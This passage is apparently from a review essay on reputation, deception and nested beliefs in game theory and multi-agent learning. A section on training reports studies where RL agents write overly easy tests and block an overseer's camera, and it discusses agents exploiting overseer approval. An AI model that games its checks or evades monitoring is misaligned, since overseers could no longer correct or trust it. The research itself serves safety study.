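| Selfish planner's expected total | 5 | 4 |

The equilibrium observer expects every planner to give back in round 1, so it learns nothing when one does. In round 2, a selfish planner randomises like Kreps and Wilson's weak incumbent. Keeping the money earns it 3, while giving back earns it 1 now and a two-thirds chance of 3 in the last round, for the same expected total of 3.

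Out of 100 planners, 40 are reliable and 60 are selfish. All 100 give back twice to the naive observer, who is then 94% confident that each one is reliable, although only 40% are. Only 80 give back twice to the equilibrium observer, who is then 50% confident in each, which is correct because 40 of the 80 are reliable. Selfish planners still benefit from imitating reliable ones when observers expect it, but they can no longer make observers systematically wrong.

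### Beliefs about beliefs

Planners face a similar problem when they can't see the state of the world. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) uses the example of a player choosing between two doors. One hides a prize with a payoff of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a payoff of −100. Listening has a payoff of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. One growl raises the player's belief that the tiger is on that side from 0.50 to 0.85, and a second growl from the same side raises it to 0.97. The player doesn't need to remember the growls, because the current belief contains everything relevant to the next choice. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

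A POMDP treats other agents' actions as random noise, so the planner never learns to predict them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, adds models of the other agents to the hidden state. In some simple models, the other agent picks each action with a fixed probability. Other models give the agent preferences and beliefs, which can include beliefs about the planner, and assume that it chooses the best action given both. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore count an agent's beliefs as part of its type, a broader meaning than the word has in the chain-store models.

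When the other agent acts, the planner gives more weight to the models that made this action likely. It also updates the beliefs inside each model, since the other agent has learned something too. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prefer this approach to looking for an equilibrium because a game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium strategy doesn't specify how to deal with a partner who isn't following the equilibrium. However, their approach can lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, which the modeller has to cut off somewhere.

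The usual solution is to give each agent a theory-of-mind level. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) defines a level −1 agent as one with no evolving model of its partner. A level 0 agent infers what kind of partner it has, and a level 1 agent also infers what its partner believes about it. Each agent assumes that its partner is exactly one level below it, so a level 2 agent models a level 1 partner. In the three-round example, the naive observer is at level 0 and the planner is at level 1. Hula and colleagues cite an estimate from other games that people take about 1.5 such steps of reasoning on average.

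A simpler model is enough if the observer only watches. In an observer-aware Markov decision process, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021, the planner's reward depends directly on the observer's belief about its type. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends this model to planners that can't fully see the state of the world. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to planners that want the observer to be right, so they choose plans that make their true goal easy to recognise. Such planners can still fail if they misjudge how the observer sees the task.

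### The ten-round trust task

In a larger, ten-round version of the trust game, the investor receives 20 units each round and can send any part of them to the trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee can return any part of the tripled amount. *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games* (Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, 2008) models this task with players who reason about each other to a limited number of levels and are unsure of each other's motives.

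The players differ in "guilt", a dislike of earning more than their partner. In Hula and colleagues' version, a player values a round at its own earnings minus α times any lead over its partner. When an investor sends all 20, the trustee receives 60. Keeping everything is then worth 60 − 60α to the trustee, while returning half is worth 30, so a trustee with α above 0.5 prefers to share. Hula and colleagues use three types: greedy (α = 0), pragmatic (0.4) and guilty (1). A guilty trustee would share even in the last round. A pragmatic trustee values keeping everything at 36 and sharing at 30, so a small future gain is enough to make it share.

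In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated games, a trustee with a guilt of 0.3 faces an investor who thinks the trustee's guilt is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The investor sends 15, and the trustee returns 30 of the 45 it receives. This leaves the trustee with 15 and the investor with 35, but it raises the investor's belief in the more generous type to about 0.75. Sending all 20 now looks best to the investor. The trustee then returns less, investments dwindle, and the trustee tries to win the investor back in rounds 5 and 7. Researchers call it "coaxing" when a trustee returns more than an equal split to attract larger investments.

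To calculate such plans exactly, a computer would have to consider every possible course of the game. Hula and colleagues allow only five sizes of investment and five of repayment, but each round has 21 possible outcomes, because an investment of nothing leaves nothing to return. A game of ten rounds can therefore go about 17 trillion ways.

They avoid this by adapting Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action from a sample of simulated games. For each simulation, the planner draws a type for its partner at random, according to its current belief, and plays forward as if the partner were that type. At points it has visited before, it favours actions that have done well on average, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new point, it uses a crude rule to finish the simulation, then adds the result to the running average of every action along the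 way. Over thousands of simulations, the planner spends most of its effort on promising lines of play. The simulated partner also has to learn about the planner during the game, so it keeps its own belief and updates it after each move.

Hula and colleagues found that 25,000 simulations were enough for a fairly stable first move and took less than two minutes on the computers they used in 2015. With 10,000 simulations, the method was about 200 times faster than the earlier one for players that look two rounds ahead. The extra speed let them study players that look seven rounds ahead, who behaved almost the same as players that look nine rounds ahead.

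### What depth and foresight do

In the simulations, pragmatic trustees at level 1 who looked seven rounds ahead coaxed investors into sending large amounts. A guilty investor at level 0 believed until near the end that such a trustee was guilty too. A level 2 investor who also looked seven rounds ahead remained unsure whether the trustee was guilty or pragmatic, and began to cut its investments soon after the trustee turned greedy.

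Guilty trustees also coax investors into sending more. At level 0, a guilty trustee returns what it thinks is fair without considering the effect on the investor, and that amount isn't enough to persuade a pragmatic investor to send much more. At level 1, it returns more, which raises investments. Reputation management thus helps a trustee with good motives make them known, but the investor sees much the same early generosity from a pragmatic trustee who plans to stop.

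Deception works poorly when the planning horizon is short. Pragmatic trustees who looked only two rounds ahead took their profit too early and never built up much trust. Planning further ahead could also make up for a lower level. A level 2 investor should be able to see through a level 1 trustee, but when the investor looked two rounds ahead and the trustee looked seven, the trustee exploited the investor for almost the entire game.

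The players' limited reasoning helps to produce these results. They infer only their partner's guilt, and assume that the partner has the same horizon as they do and a level one lower. They also learn slowly. Each type starts with a weight of 1, and after each of the partner's moves, the player adds to each type's weight the probability that this type would have made that move. If the probabilities for the three types are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the belief in the third type rises from 0.33 to 1.6/3.9 = 0.41. Bayes' rule for a partner with a fixed type would raise it to 0.67. Because they learn slowly, players take longer both to trust a partner and to notice that the partner has changed course.

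Hula and colleagues fitted the model to 195 pairs of people who had played the task. It predicted their choices somewhat better than chance. By their measure, the options players chose had a typical predicted probability of about 31%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Investors seemed to plan less far ahead with some groups of trustees, including people with borderline personality disorder. But the fitted planning horizons are hard to interpret. In simulations with short-sighted trustees, the method often misclassified far-sighted investors as short-sighted, because looking ahead gave them no advantage.

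A higher level does not always bring higher earnings, either. In Ray and colleagues' simulations, where level 0 is the naive player, level-1 investors paired with cooperative trustees earned the most. Level-2 investors usually sent less.

### Buyers who hide what they want

A planner may also want others to learn as little as possible. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and the distances, then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer must purchase one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. A naive buyer who makes no errors therefore picks the apple whenever she values it at more than its distance.

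Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If she walks to the orange, she gains 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. A seller who assumes her choice is sincere then infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges about 9 for the next one, so she gains only another 0.5, for a total of 1. If she walks to the apple instead, she loses 0.5 at first. The seller then infers only that she values the apple at more than 1, and charges about 5 for either fruit. She buys the orange for a gain of 4.5, for a total of 4.

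Alon and colleagues' level 1 buyers plan around what the seller will infer from their choice. When one fruit is very close, they take it regardless of which fruit they prefer. A level 2 seller expects this and ignores such a choice, but treats a walk to the more distant fruit as very strong evidence that the buyer likes that fruit. A level 3 buyer anticipates this scepticism but can do little to improve on the level 1 strategy, because the seller would charge her a high price for whichever fruit she seemed to prefer.

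They measure these effects in three ways. Mutual information is how much someone could learn about the buyer's preferences from her choice. If both fruits are 5 steps away and she always takes her favourite, her choice rules out half of the possible preferences, which is one bit of information. If she always takes the nearer fruit, her choice gives no information about her preferences. The other two measures use relative entropy, the measure of prediction error in Gossner's bounds. One compares the seller's beliefs before and after the choice, which shows how much the seller trusts the signal. The other compares the buyer's actual strategy with the one the seller assumes. Level 1 buyers reveal much less than naive ones, and the level 0 seller's assumptions about them are badly wrong. The level 2 seller's beliefs move less, and its assumptions about a level 3 buyer are much closer to the truth.

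These buyers deceive and these sellers doubt without being programmed to, because each maximises its own reward and those rewards conflict. Alon and colleagues suggest that the advantage of going up another level may shrink quickly, but add that this depends on the level 2 seller's cautious prices.

An agent can be too sceptical of its partner. If it always assumes that its partner reasons one level below it, it will look for tricks in the behaviour of someone who isn't planning any. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that honest partners were deceiving them, and lost money as a result.

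An observer may be able to defend itself against deception without understanding it. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues study a 12-round game in which a sender offers a receiver a share of some money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver thinks the sender either bargains, in which case refusing low offers should bring better ones, or makes random offers, in which case refusing is pointless. A level 1 sender starts with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would be unlikely to make. Once the receiver believes the offers are random, the sender cuts them sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one.

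But a long run of low offers doesn't look random. Alon and colleagues let the receiver check whether the whole pattern of offers fits the type it believes the sender to be. If it doesn't, the receiver stops relying on its model and switches to a defensive strategy, which might mean leaving the game. The threat of this switch led to a fairer division of the money, even though the receiver still couldn't represent what the sender was doing.

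### Scores instead of beliefs

Another way to avoid reasoning about beliefs about beliefs is to replace them with numbers. *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (Rens, Nayak and Meyer, 2018) proposed a model called RepNet, in which each agent tracks the image that every agent has of every other, on a scale from −1 to 1. An agent's reputation is an average of these images, in which opinions from well-regarded agents count for more and a bad opinion from a badly regarded agent counts in its favour. In the paper's example, an agent that wants to trade expects a 10% chance of success if its reputation is −0.6 and 90% if it is 0.6, so it can plan to improve its reputation before making an offer.

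*Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents* (Maoujoud and Rens, 2020) corrected mathematical errors in the proposal and implemented a simpler version. In this version, a good experience of size i raises an image v by (1 − v)i, and a bad one lowers it by (1 + v)i. Two good experiences of size 0.5 raise an image from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. One bad experience of the same size then lowers it to −0.125, so an agent with a high reputation has more to lose.

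In the first experiment, a buyer faced a seller who refused every offer for 20 rounds, accepted every offer for the next 60, and then refused again. The buyer adapted faster when its plans took its own reputation into account. But the seller followed a fixed schedule, so nothing the buyer did could change its responses. The experiment therefore tests how well the buyer notices changes in the seller, but not whether it can earn trust.

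The second experiment exposed a flaw in how the RepNet agent plans. After watching one trader refuse all offers from another, the agent lowered its estimate of the first trader's reputation and raised its estimate of the second's. It still preferred to trade with the first, because that trader had recently accepted the agent's offers. The agent's plans depend on its own reputation and on how others have treated it directly. Maoujoud and Rens suggest adding the other trader's reputation to the calculation.

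Scores also leave out the reasons for an action. Rens and colleagues recognise that an agent may treat another badly because the other deserves it or because the agent itself is bad, but a single number can't separate the two. It also can't represent an observer's suspicion that a good deed is an investment. In the three-round game, the equilibrium observer learned nothing from the first return because it expected even selfish planners to make one, whereas a score would have gone up.

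### What computers can solve

Planning under uncertainty is hard even for a single agent. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reviews known results showing that exact planning over a fixed number of rounds is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. If the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

Each added level of nested beliefs multiplies the planning work. According to Alon and colleagues, a planner at level k that considers M possible models of the other agent must solve Mᵏ planning problems. With three models, there are 3 problems at level 1 and 27 at level 3, and each may be large. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that in one standard method, the number of dimensions of the belief grows exponentially with the other agent's planning horizon. Modeling a far-sighted observer therefore takes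 a lot of computation, even for a short-sighted planner.

Approximation helps with parts of the problem. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent nested beliefs by a sample of possible states and models. This makes it easier to track beliefs, but not to choose among a vast number of plans. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) trains neural networks to speed up the inference.

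Recent progress has been clearest for planners that face no other agent. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) uses a neural network to compress a belief into a code and update it after each observation. On the two test problems with the most complex beliefs, it beat every competing method by a large margin. A planner could in principle use similar codes for an observer's beliefs, but the observer would also act and revise its beliefs in response to the planner.

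Some planners learn about other agents without considering what those agents learn about them. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes several that hold beliefs about other agents' policies. One of them updates its beliefs after every move and then plans again. If each candidate policy is a fixed chance of trusting, this planner would keep the money in the first round of the three-round game, because it does not model how its choice affects the observer's later trust. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) includes this effect in a method for cooperating agents. Its planner predicts what the other agent would do given that agent's beliefs, and how those beliefs would then change, before planning the next step.

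Language models can estimate another agent's beliefs without solving a nested planning problem. In *Playing Along* (2026), one language model protects private information from an attacker, and a second checks whether the first correctly predicted the attacker's beliefs and trust.

The observer may also improve with experience. After many three-round games with selfish planners, even the naive observer could notice that two returns don't reliably predict a third. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies this kind of problem, in which a planner hides its destination over repeated journeys while the observer learns.

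## How far ahead must an agent look before reputation pays?

An agent building a reputation usually gives up something now in return for gains in later rounds, so it makes sense only if the agent gives those rounds enough weight. The weight needed depends on how much the agent gives up, how large the later gains are and how soon they begin.

### Thresholds for patience

Take an endless chain-store game in which a single fight deters every later rival. In the general form of the payoffs, fighting costs the incumbent 1 compared with sharing, and then brings in *a* in each later round instead of 0. With a discount factor of δ, the later rounds are worth

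a(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = aδ/(1 − δ).

Fighting pays if this is at least 1, so δ must be at least 1/(1 + a). With Selten's payoffs, a = 1.5 and the threshold is 0.4, as found earlier. If a price war costs five times what a quiet town brings in, a = 0.2 and the threshold rises to 0.83.

Rivals may need to see several fights before they stay away. If they need to see k fights, the incumbent loses 1 in each of the first k rounds and earns *a* in each round after that. Fighting is then worthwhile if δᵏ ≥ 1/(1 + a). For three fights and a = 1.5, δ must be at least 0.74.

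*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a donation game. Players alternate between giving and receiving, never meet the same partner twice, and can see who has ever refused to give. A donor who keeps a clean record loses c in one round and receives b in the next, so each pair of rounds is worth −c + δb to her. If she refuses, nobody helps her again and she gets 0. Giving is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least c/b, or 1/3 when c = 1 and b = 3. If she had to wait three rounds for each return, δ³ would have to be at least 1/3, which requires a δ of at least 0.69.

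This punishment works only if a donor can turn away someone with a bad record without spoiling her own, because otherwise a patient donor would rather help him. Zhu and colleagues show that if only the two partners see what the donor did, nobody gives, whatever the discount factor. Truthful public reports from recipients can support giving at the same discount-factor threshold as the full record, but the game always has another equilibrium in which nobody gives.

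### Thresholds for planning

Now suppose the incumbent gives full weight to the current round and the next P rounds, and none to later ones. If rivals need to see k fights, the incumbent weighs the losses from those fights against the gains from P + 1 − k quiet rounds. Fighting is worthwhile if a(P + 1 − k) is greater than k.

| Fights needed | Lowest δ, a = 1.5 | Smallest P, a = 1.5 | Lowest δ, a = 0.2 | Smallest P, a = 0.2 |
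|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 5 | 0.94 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 10 | 0.97 | 36 |

When one good or aggressive act is enough to convince observers, an agent may need little foresight. Looking one round ahead is enough in the donation game whenever b is greater than c, and in the three-round trust example, where returning the money now and keeping it next time earns 4 instead of 3. An agent with P = 0 never invests in these games.

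These figures assume that observers keep responding to the record beyond the agent's horizon. If the agent instead expected everyone to stop caring about the future at that point, it would treat its horizon as the last round, and Selten's induction would apply.

### A known end, an uncertain end and a late start

Players who know which round is last have no reason to plan beyond it, and Hula and colleagues end their planners' horizons there. The usable horizon therefore shrinks as the game nears its end, which discourages agents from building new reputations earlier than it makes them give up existing ones. For example, with a = 1.5, an incumbent that needs three fights should start only if at least six rounds remain, including the current one. If it has already fought twice, the third fight is worthwhile as long as at least one more rival is still to come.

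If the observers can also reason backwards from the end, Selten's induction removes the incentive to build a reputation in every round. Zhu and colleagues prove that nobody gives in any round of a donation game with a known end, even if everyone can see the full record.

People seem to change their behaviour when they know that no further rounds will follow. *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* reports an experiment on how far people let a partner influence their choices. In a final block, participants learned that the experiment would end after their own turns, although their partners would still see what they chose. Their partners' influence on them fell slightly but significantly. The final block also changed the order of turns, which may account for some of the drop.

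Suppose instead that the end is uncertain, and that after each round there is a 90% chance of another. The game lasts ten rounds on average, but no round is certain to be the last, and the expected future is always equally long. The 90% works like a discount factor, and since it is well above 1/3, players can sustain giving. If they also discount payoffs, their effective discount factor is the product of the two numbers. Uncertainty stops helping if everyone knows that the game can't go beyond, say, round 100, because fully rational players can then reason backwards from there.

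An agent that starts late has fewer rounds in which to recover what it gives up to build a reputation, and it may also have a bad record to repair. One forgiving observer in the earlier trust examples multiplied the odds that the agent was reliable by 4.5 after each return and divided them by 8 after each failure, so the agent needed about 1.4 returns to offset each failure. If the observer never forgives, an agent that has already been caught failing cannot start late.

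### How far ahead people look

*Aberrant neural computation of social controllability in nicotine-dependent humans* (Gu, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) measured forward planning in a bargaining game. In each round, a simulated partner offered the participant part of $20, starting with $5 and never going above $9. On average, refusing raised the next offer by $1 and accepting lowered it by $1, but refusing left both players with nothing for that round. The partner changed every round but always came from the same team, so refusing had much the same effect as building a reputation for turning down low offers.

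Refusing $5 makes each later offer about $2 higher than accepting would. For someone who cares only about money, refusing therefore pays only if they take at least three later rounds into account. Gu and colleagues compared models with different horizons in 25 non-smokers and 17 smokers. Every model in which people look ahead explained the choices better than those in which they do not. They chose a model in which people look two rounds ahead, which predicted about 86% of choices. In this model, people also dislike offers below what they have come to expect, so they lose less by refusing them. The model can therefore explain refusals of $5 despite its short horizon.

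The smokers received $4.50 on average and the non-smokers $5.98. The same two-round model fitted both groups, but it estimated that smokers acted as if each choice moved the next offer by $0.35, compared with $1.40 for non-smokers. In an online sample of 72 smokers and 147 non-smokers, the gap was much smaller, $1.12 for smokers and $1.35 for non-smokers, and only just statistically significant.

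Someone can therefore look far enough ahead and still invest too little, because she underestimates how much others will respond. Likewise, if a = 1.5 and an incumbent thinks a fight has only a one-in-four chance of deterring later rivals, it must look three rounds ahead instead of one for fighting to pay.

Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Round Trust Game quantifies inter-individual differences in Social Exchange*, estimated how many rounds ahead 784 people aged 14 to 25 planned, on a scale from one to four. Participants played ten rounds as investors against a computer that imitated adult trustees, but believed they were playing with another participant. Older participants invested more, but they did not plan further ahead. In the model, a greater willingness to put money at risk accounted for the increase. People from poorer neighbourhoods planned slightly further ahead,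 perhaps because they were warier of being exploited.

Early education may have a lasting effect on how far ahead people plan. In the 1970s, an American project randomly assigned children from low-income families to receive five years of intensive early education or only basic support. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018) tested 42 people from the first group and 36 from the second when they were between 39 and 45. Those who had received the education planned further ahead in a ten-round trust game. Because the children were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of a cause than the link with neighbourhood, although only 78 of the original 111 took part.

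Both trust-game studies measured how far ahead investors look, which they do largely to avoid being exploited. The trustee has more to gain from a reputation for honesty, so these horizons are better evidence of people's caution towards others than of how they build their own reputations.

*The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better planners invest more in potential partners. Its 297 adult participants completed a planning puzzle, several tests of patience and risk-taking, and three games in which a favour might bring a return. More patient people tended to invest more in all three games, although no single patience test predicted investment in all of them, and one link narrowly missed statistical significance. Better planners did not invest more, and in one game they helped less. Keupp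 and colleagues suggest that planning skill may make no difference once people have a minimum of foresight. This fits the calculation for games where one favour is enough. But the tests explained only about 5 to 10% of the differences in how much people invested.

### Training a machine to care only about the present

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward, normally counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. A developer can instead train it only on the reward for the current step. Its discount factor or planning horizon is then effectively zero, which is below every threshold above, so the program should have no reason to invest in a reputation.

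Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that such an incentive can come back even if the rewards stay the same. In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

The previous action serves as a public record of the last round. Cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.5. Simple learners trained on the current reward defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate.

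One reason is that the replacement step can reward results that build up over several rounds, although each learner's own training does not. Another is that learners tend to repeat their previous action. Suppose a learner does so 90% of the time. When it cooperates, it earns 0 if it also cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. When it defects, it earns −0.5 if it also defected in the previous round and 0.5 if it cooperated, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. Cooperation looks better, even though defecting would have earned 0.5 more in every round.

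This second effect can arise without any replacement. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner mostly cooperated. They had to choose the starting conditions to get this result; otherwise, the learner always defected.

Moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every round largely prevented the problem in these tests. Another learner then received the benefit of its cooperation, much as if its record were under someone else's name. The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender change both faster.

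None of these learners modeled what an observer believes. Good records spread because they went together with high scores. So a developer who trains a system one step at a time but keeps the versions that do best over a longer period may still select for reputation building.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train an agent on one step at a time without making it useless at longer tasks. An overseer judges how helpful each action will be later, and the agent is trained on that approval together with any immediate reward. The paper proves that such an agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

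In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. One-step training did not, and the resulting programs did better on separate, more thorough tests. In another experiment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and was supposed to stop after one box. It could push in a second by blocking a camera. Agents trained one step at a time left the camera alone, but agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to block it.

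In both cases, the agent's early actions could weaken later checks on it, and one-step training removed the incentive to do this. Neither experiment included an observer who was unsure of the agent's type, so they are only indirect evidence about reputation. By the same logic, though, an agent trained this way has no reason to behave well early on in order to be judged more leniently later.

A short-sighted agent may still build a reputation if its overseer wants it to. An overseer who expects honesty to win customers will approve of honest actions now, and the agent will learn to take them. Because the overseer does the long-term planning, the agent is limited to strategies the overseer can understand. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out some very good strategies, and they do not recommend the method for current systems.

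The protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how the task turned out after a fixed model completed it, the agent again learned to set up later steps in its favour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the camera experiment with one that learned from examples. Under the best learned overseer, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath attributes the lower rate to very short training runs.

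*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that, even with a good overseer, a highly capable agent could exploit approval by making its current action look better than it is. One-step training removes the reward for winning the overseer's trust gradually, but an agent that can win that trust within a single step does not need to look ahead.

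## Can reinforcement learning agents learn to manage a reputation?

An agent trained on long-term reward has an incentive to build a good reputation, but it has to discover by trial and error that doing so increases its reward. Most research uses the donation game with changing partners and public reputation labels. Whether a good label is worth having depends on the rule observers use to assign it.

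### Who is judged good for doing what to whom

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998) showed that a simple rule can promote cooperation. In the rule's simplest form, players have a good reputation after helping and a bad one after refusing, and they help only those with a good reputation.

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein showed in 2001 that cooperation based on image scoring is unstable. Under image scoring, a player gets a good label for helping and a bad one for refusing, even if the recipient is a defector. Suppose that helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, and that the donor will need help in the next round, which she gets only if her label is good. With a discount factor of 0.9, a good label is worth 2.7 to her, so she gains 1.7 by helping a defector. But if everyone helps defectors, nobody has a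 reason to cooperate.

Later rules also consider whom the donor helped or refused. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) compares four common ones. The last column shows what the donor in this example gains by helping a bad recipient instead of refusing.

| Rule | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Gain from helping bad |
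|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | 1.7 |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | −1 |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | −3.7 |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | −1 |

Under simple standing, a donor can refuse to help a defector and keep her good reputation. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a defector. Shunning discourages helping defectors too, but a donor who meets one gets a bad reputation whatever she does, so a single mistaken label can spread.

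Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa also considered rules that depend on the donor's own label, and identified a "leading eight" that can maintain cooperation. Such a rule covers eight cases, because the donor and recipient may each be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. The leading eight assign the donor the same label in five of these cases. A donor who helps a good recipient is always labelled good, a donor who refuses a good recipient is always labelled bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Either label is allowed in the other three cases, which gives 2³ = 8 rules, including simple standing and stern judging.

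### Why the reward is hard to trace

A donor gives up some of her payoff as soon as she helps, but the return comes later, from someone who may never have met her. By then she may have helped or refused several others. Her action changes not only her own label but also how her next partner treats her, and therefore how observers judge that partner. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) call tracing these effects the influence attribution problem. A language model can sometimes reason through this problem, as one did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments when it compared an immediate gain of 1 with a loss of 5 in later rounds, but a simple learner has only its rewards to learn from.

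Many of these studies use Q-learning with weight on future rewards. After every action, the learner moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the new situation. If the learner can see its own label, it can first learn that a good label leads to higher rewards, and then credit the action that earned the label. Suppose it values a good label at 10 and a bad one at 7, and the discount factor is 0.9. Helping, which brings an immediate reward of −1 and a good label, is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Refusing, which brings no immediate reward and a bad label, is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

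*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Q-learners that see both players' labels. It shows that cooperation is stable under each of the leading eight if the discount factor is above c/b, the same threshold as for a donor who plans ahead. It also gives a condition for stable cooperation under image scoring when a donor sees her partner's label only some of the time. With c/b = 1/3 and a discount factor of 0.9, she must see it more than 37% of the time. But in this part of the study, agents always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to help good ones, so they never faced the choice that makes image scoring unstable.

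Always refusing to help is also an equilibrium, even under a good rule, because a good label brings no benefit if nobody helps. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that started by always refusing could still reach cooperation under each of the leading eight. Geng and colleagues attribute such escapes to chance. A learner that updates from a small sample of encounters may temporarily overestimate the value of helping, and if enough learners do so at once, helping actually becomes worthwhile.

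### A few fixed reciprocators

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, found it much harder to get learners to cooperate. Ten Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma with random partners for 10,000 episodes of 200 rounds each, while a central authority labelled them good or bad using the stern judging rule. When the benefit of help was five times its cost, they cooperated barely more than when everyone was always labelled bad. When the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation when the benefit is five times the cost.

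The two studies differ in many details, but what the learner tracks may be especially important. In Anastassacos and colleagues' study, the learner tracks only its opponent's label, so it can't record how much better it does when its own label is good.

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some learners with fixed reciprocators, agents that always helped partners labelled good and refused those labelled bad. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of five, cooperation became reliable once fixed reciprocators made up about 20% of the population. Most of the learners became reciprocators too, rather than helping everyone, because stern judging would have labelled them bad for helping defectors.

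A rough calculation explains the 20%. If the other learners refuse everyone, a good label brings an agent 5 when its next partner is a fixed reciprocator and nothing otherwise. Helping lowers its payoff by 1, so helping is worthwhile if more than one partner in five is a reciprocator. In a group of ten, each agent has nine possible partners. Two reciprocators make up 22% of them, which is enough, but one makes up only 11%. If a good label brought 2 instead of 5, about half the partners would have to be reciprocators.

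A second remedy added an "introspective" reward, the amount the agent would earn by playing against a copy of itself. This favours helping, because an agent that refuses its own copy gets nothing. The added reward raised cooperation to at most 75%. The remaining problem was that the labels have no built-in meaning, so some agents helped those labelled 1 and refused those labelled 0, while others did the reverse. Adding 5% fixed reciprocators settled which label meant "good" and raised cooperation to at least 90%.

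### When the rule treats two groups differently

Smit and Santos make the learning problem easier by having agents credit any help they receive to their own most recent decision as a donor. The agents therefore don't have to discover the link between helping and later being helped, but they still have to learn whom to help.

In one experiment, 50 learners are divided into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Observers can use one rule to judge interactions within a group and another to judge interactions between groups. Fairness is measured as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. High cooperation does not guarantee fairness. If the majority helps only its own members and the minority helps nobody, the minority gets nothing, yet about 81% of encounters still lead to help because both players come from the majority that often.

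In the mathematical analysis, the minority cannot sustain cooperation if the majority always refuses to cooperate, but a minority that always refuses does not have this effect on the majority. The combinations of rules that did best on both cooperation and fairness used simple standing or stern judging for each kind of encounter, though not necessarily the same one for both. A rule can therefore treat the groups differently and still lead to fair results.

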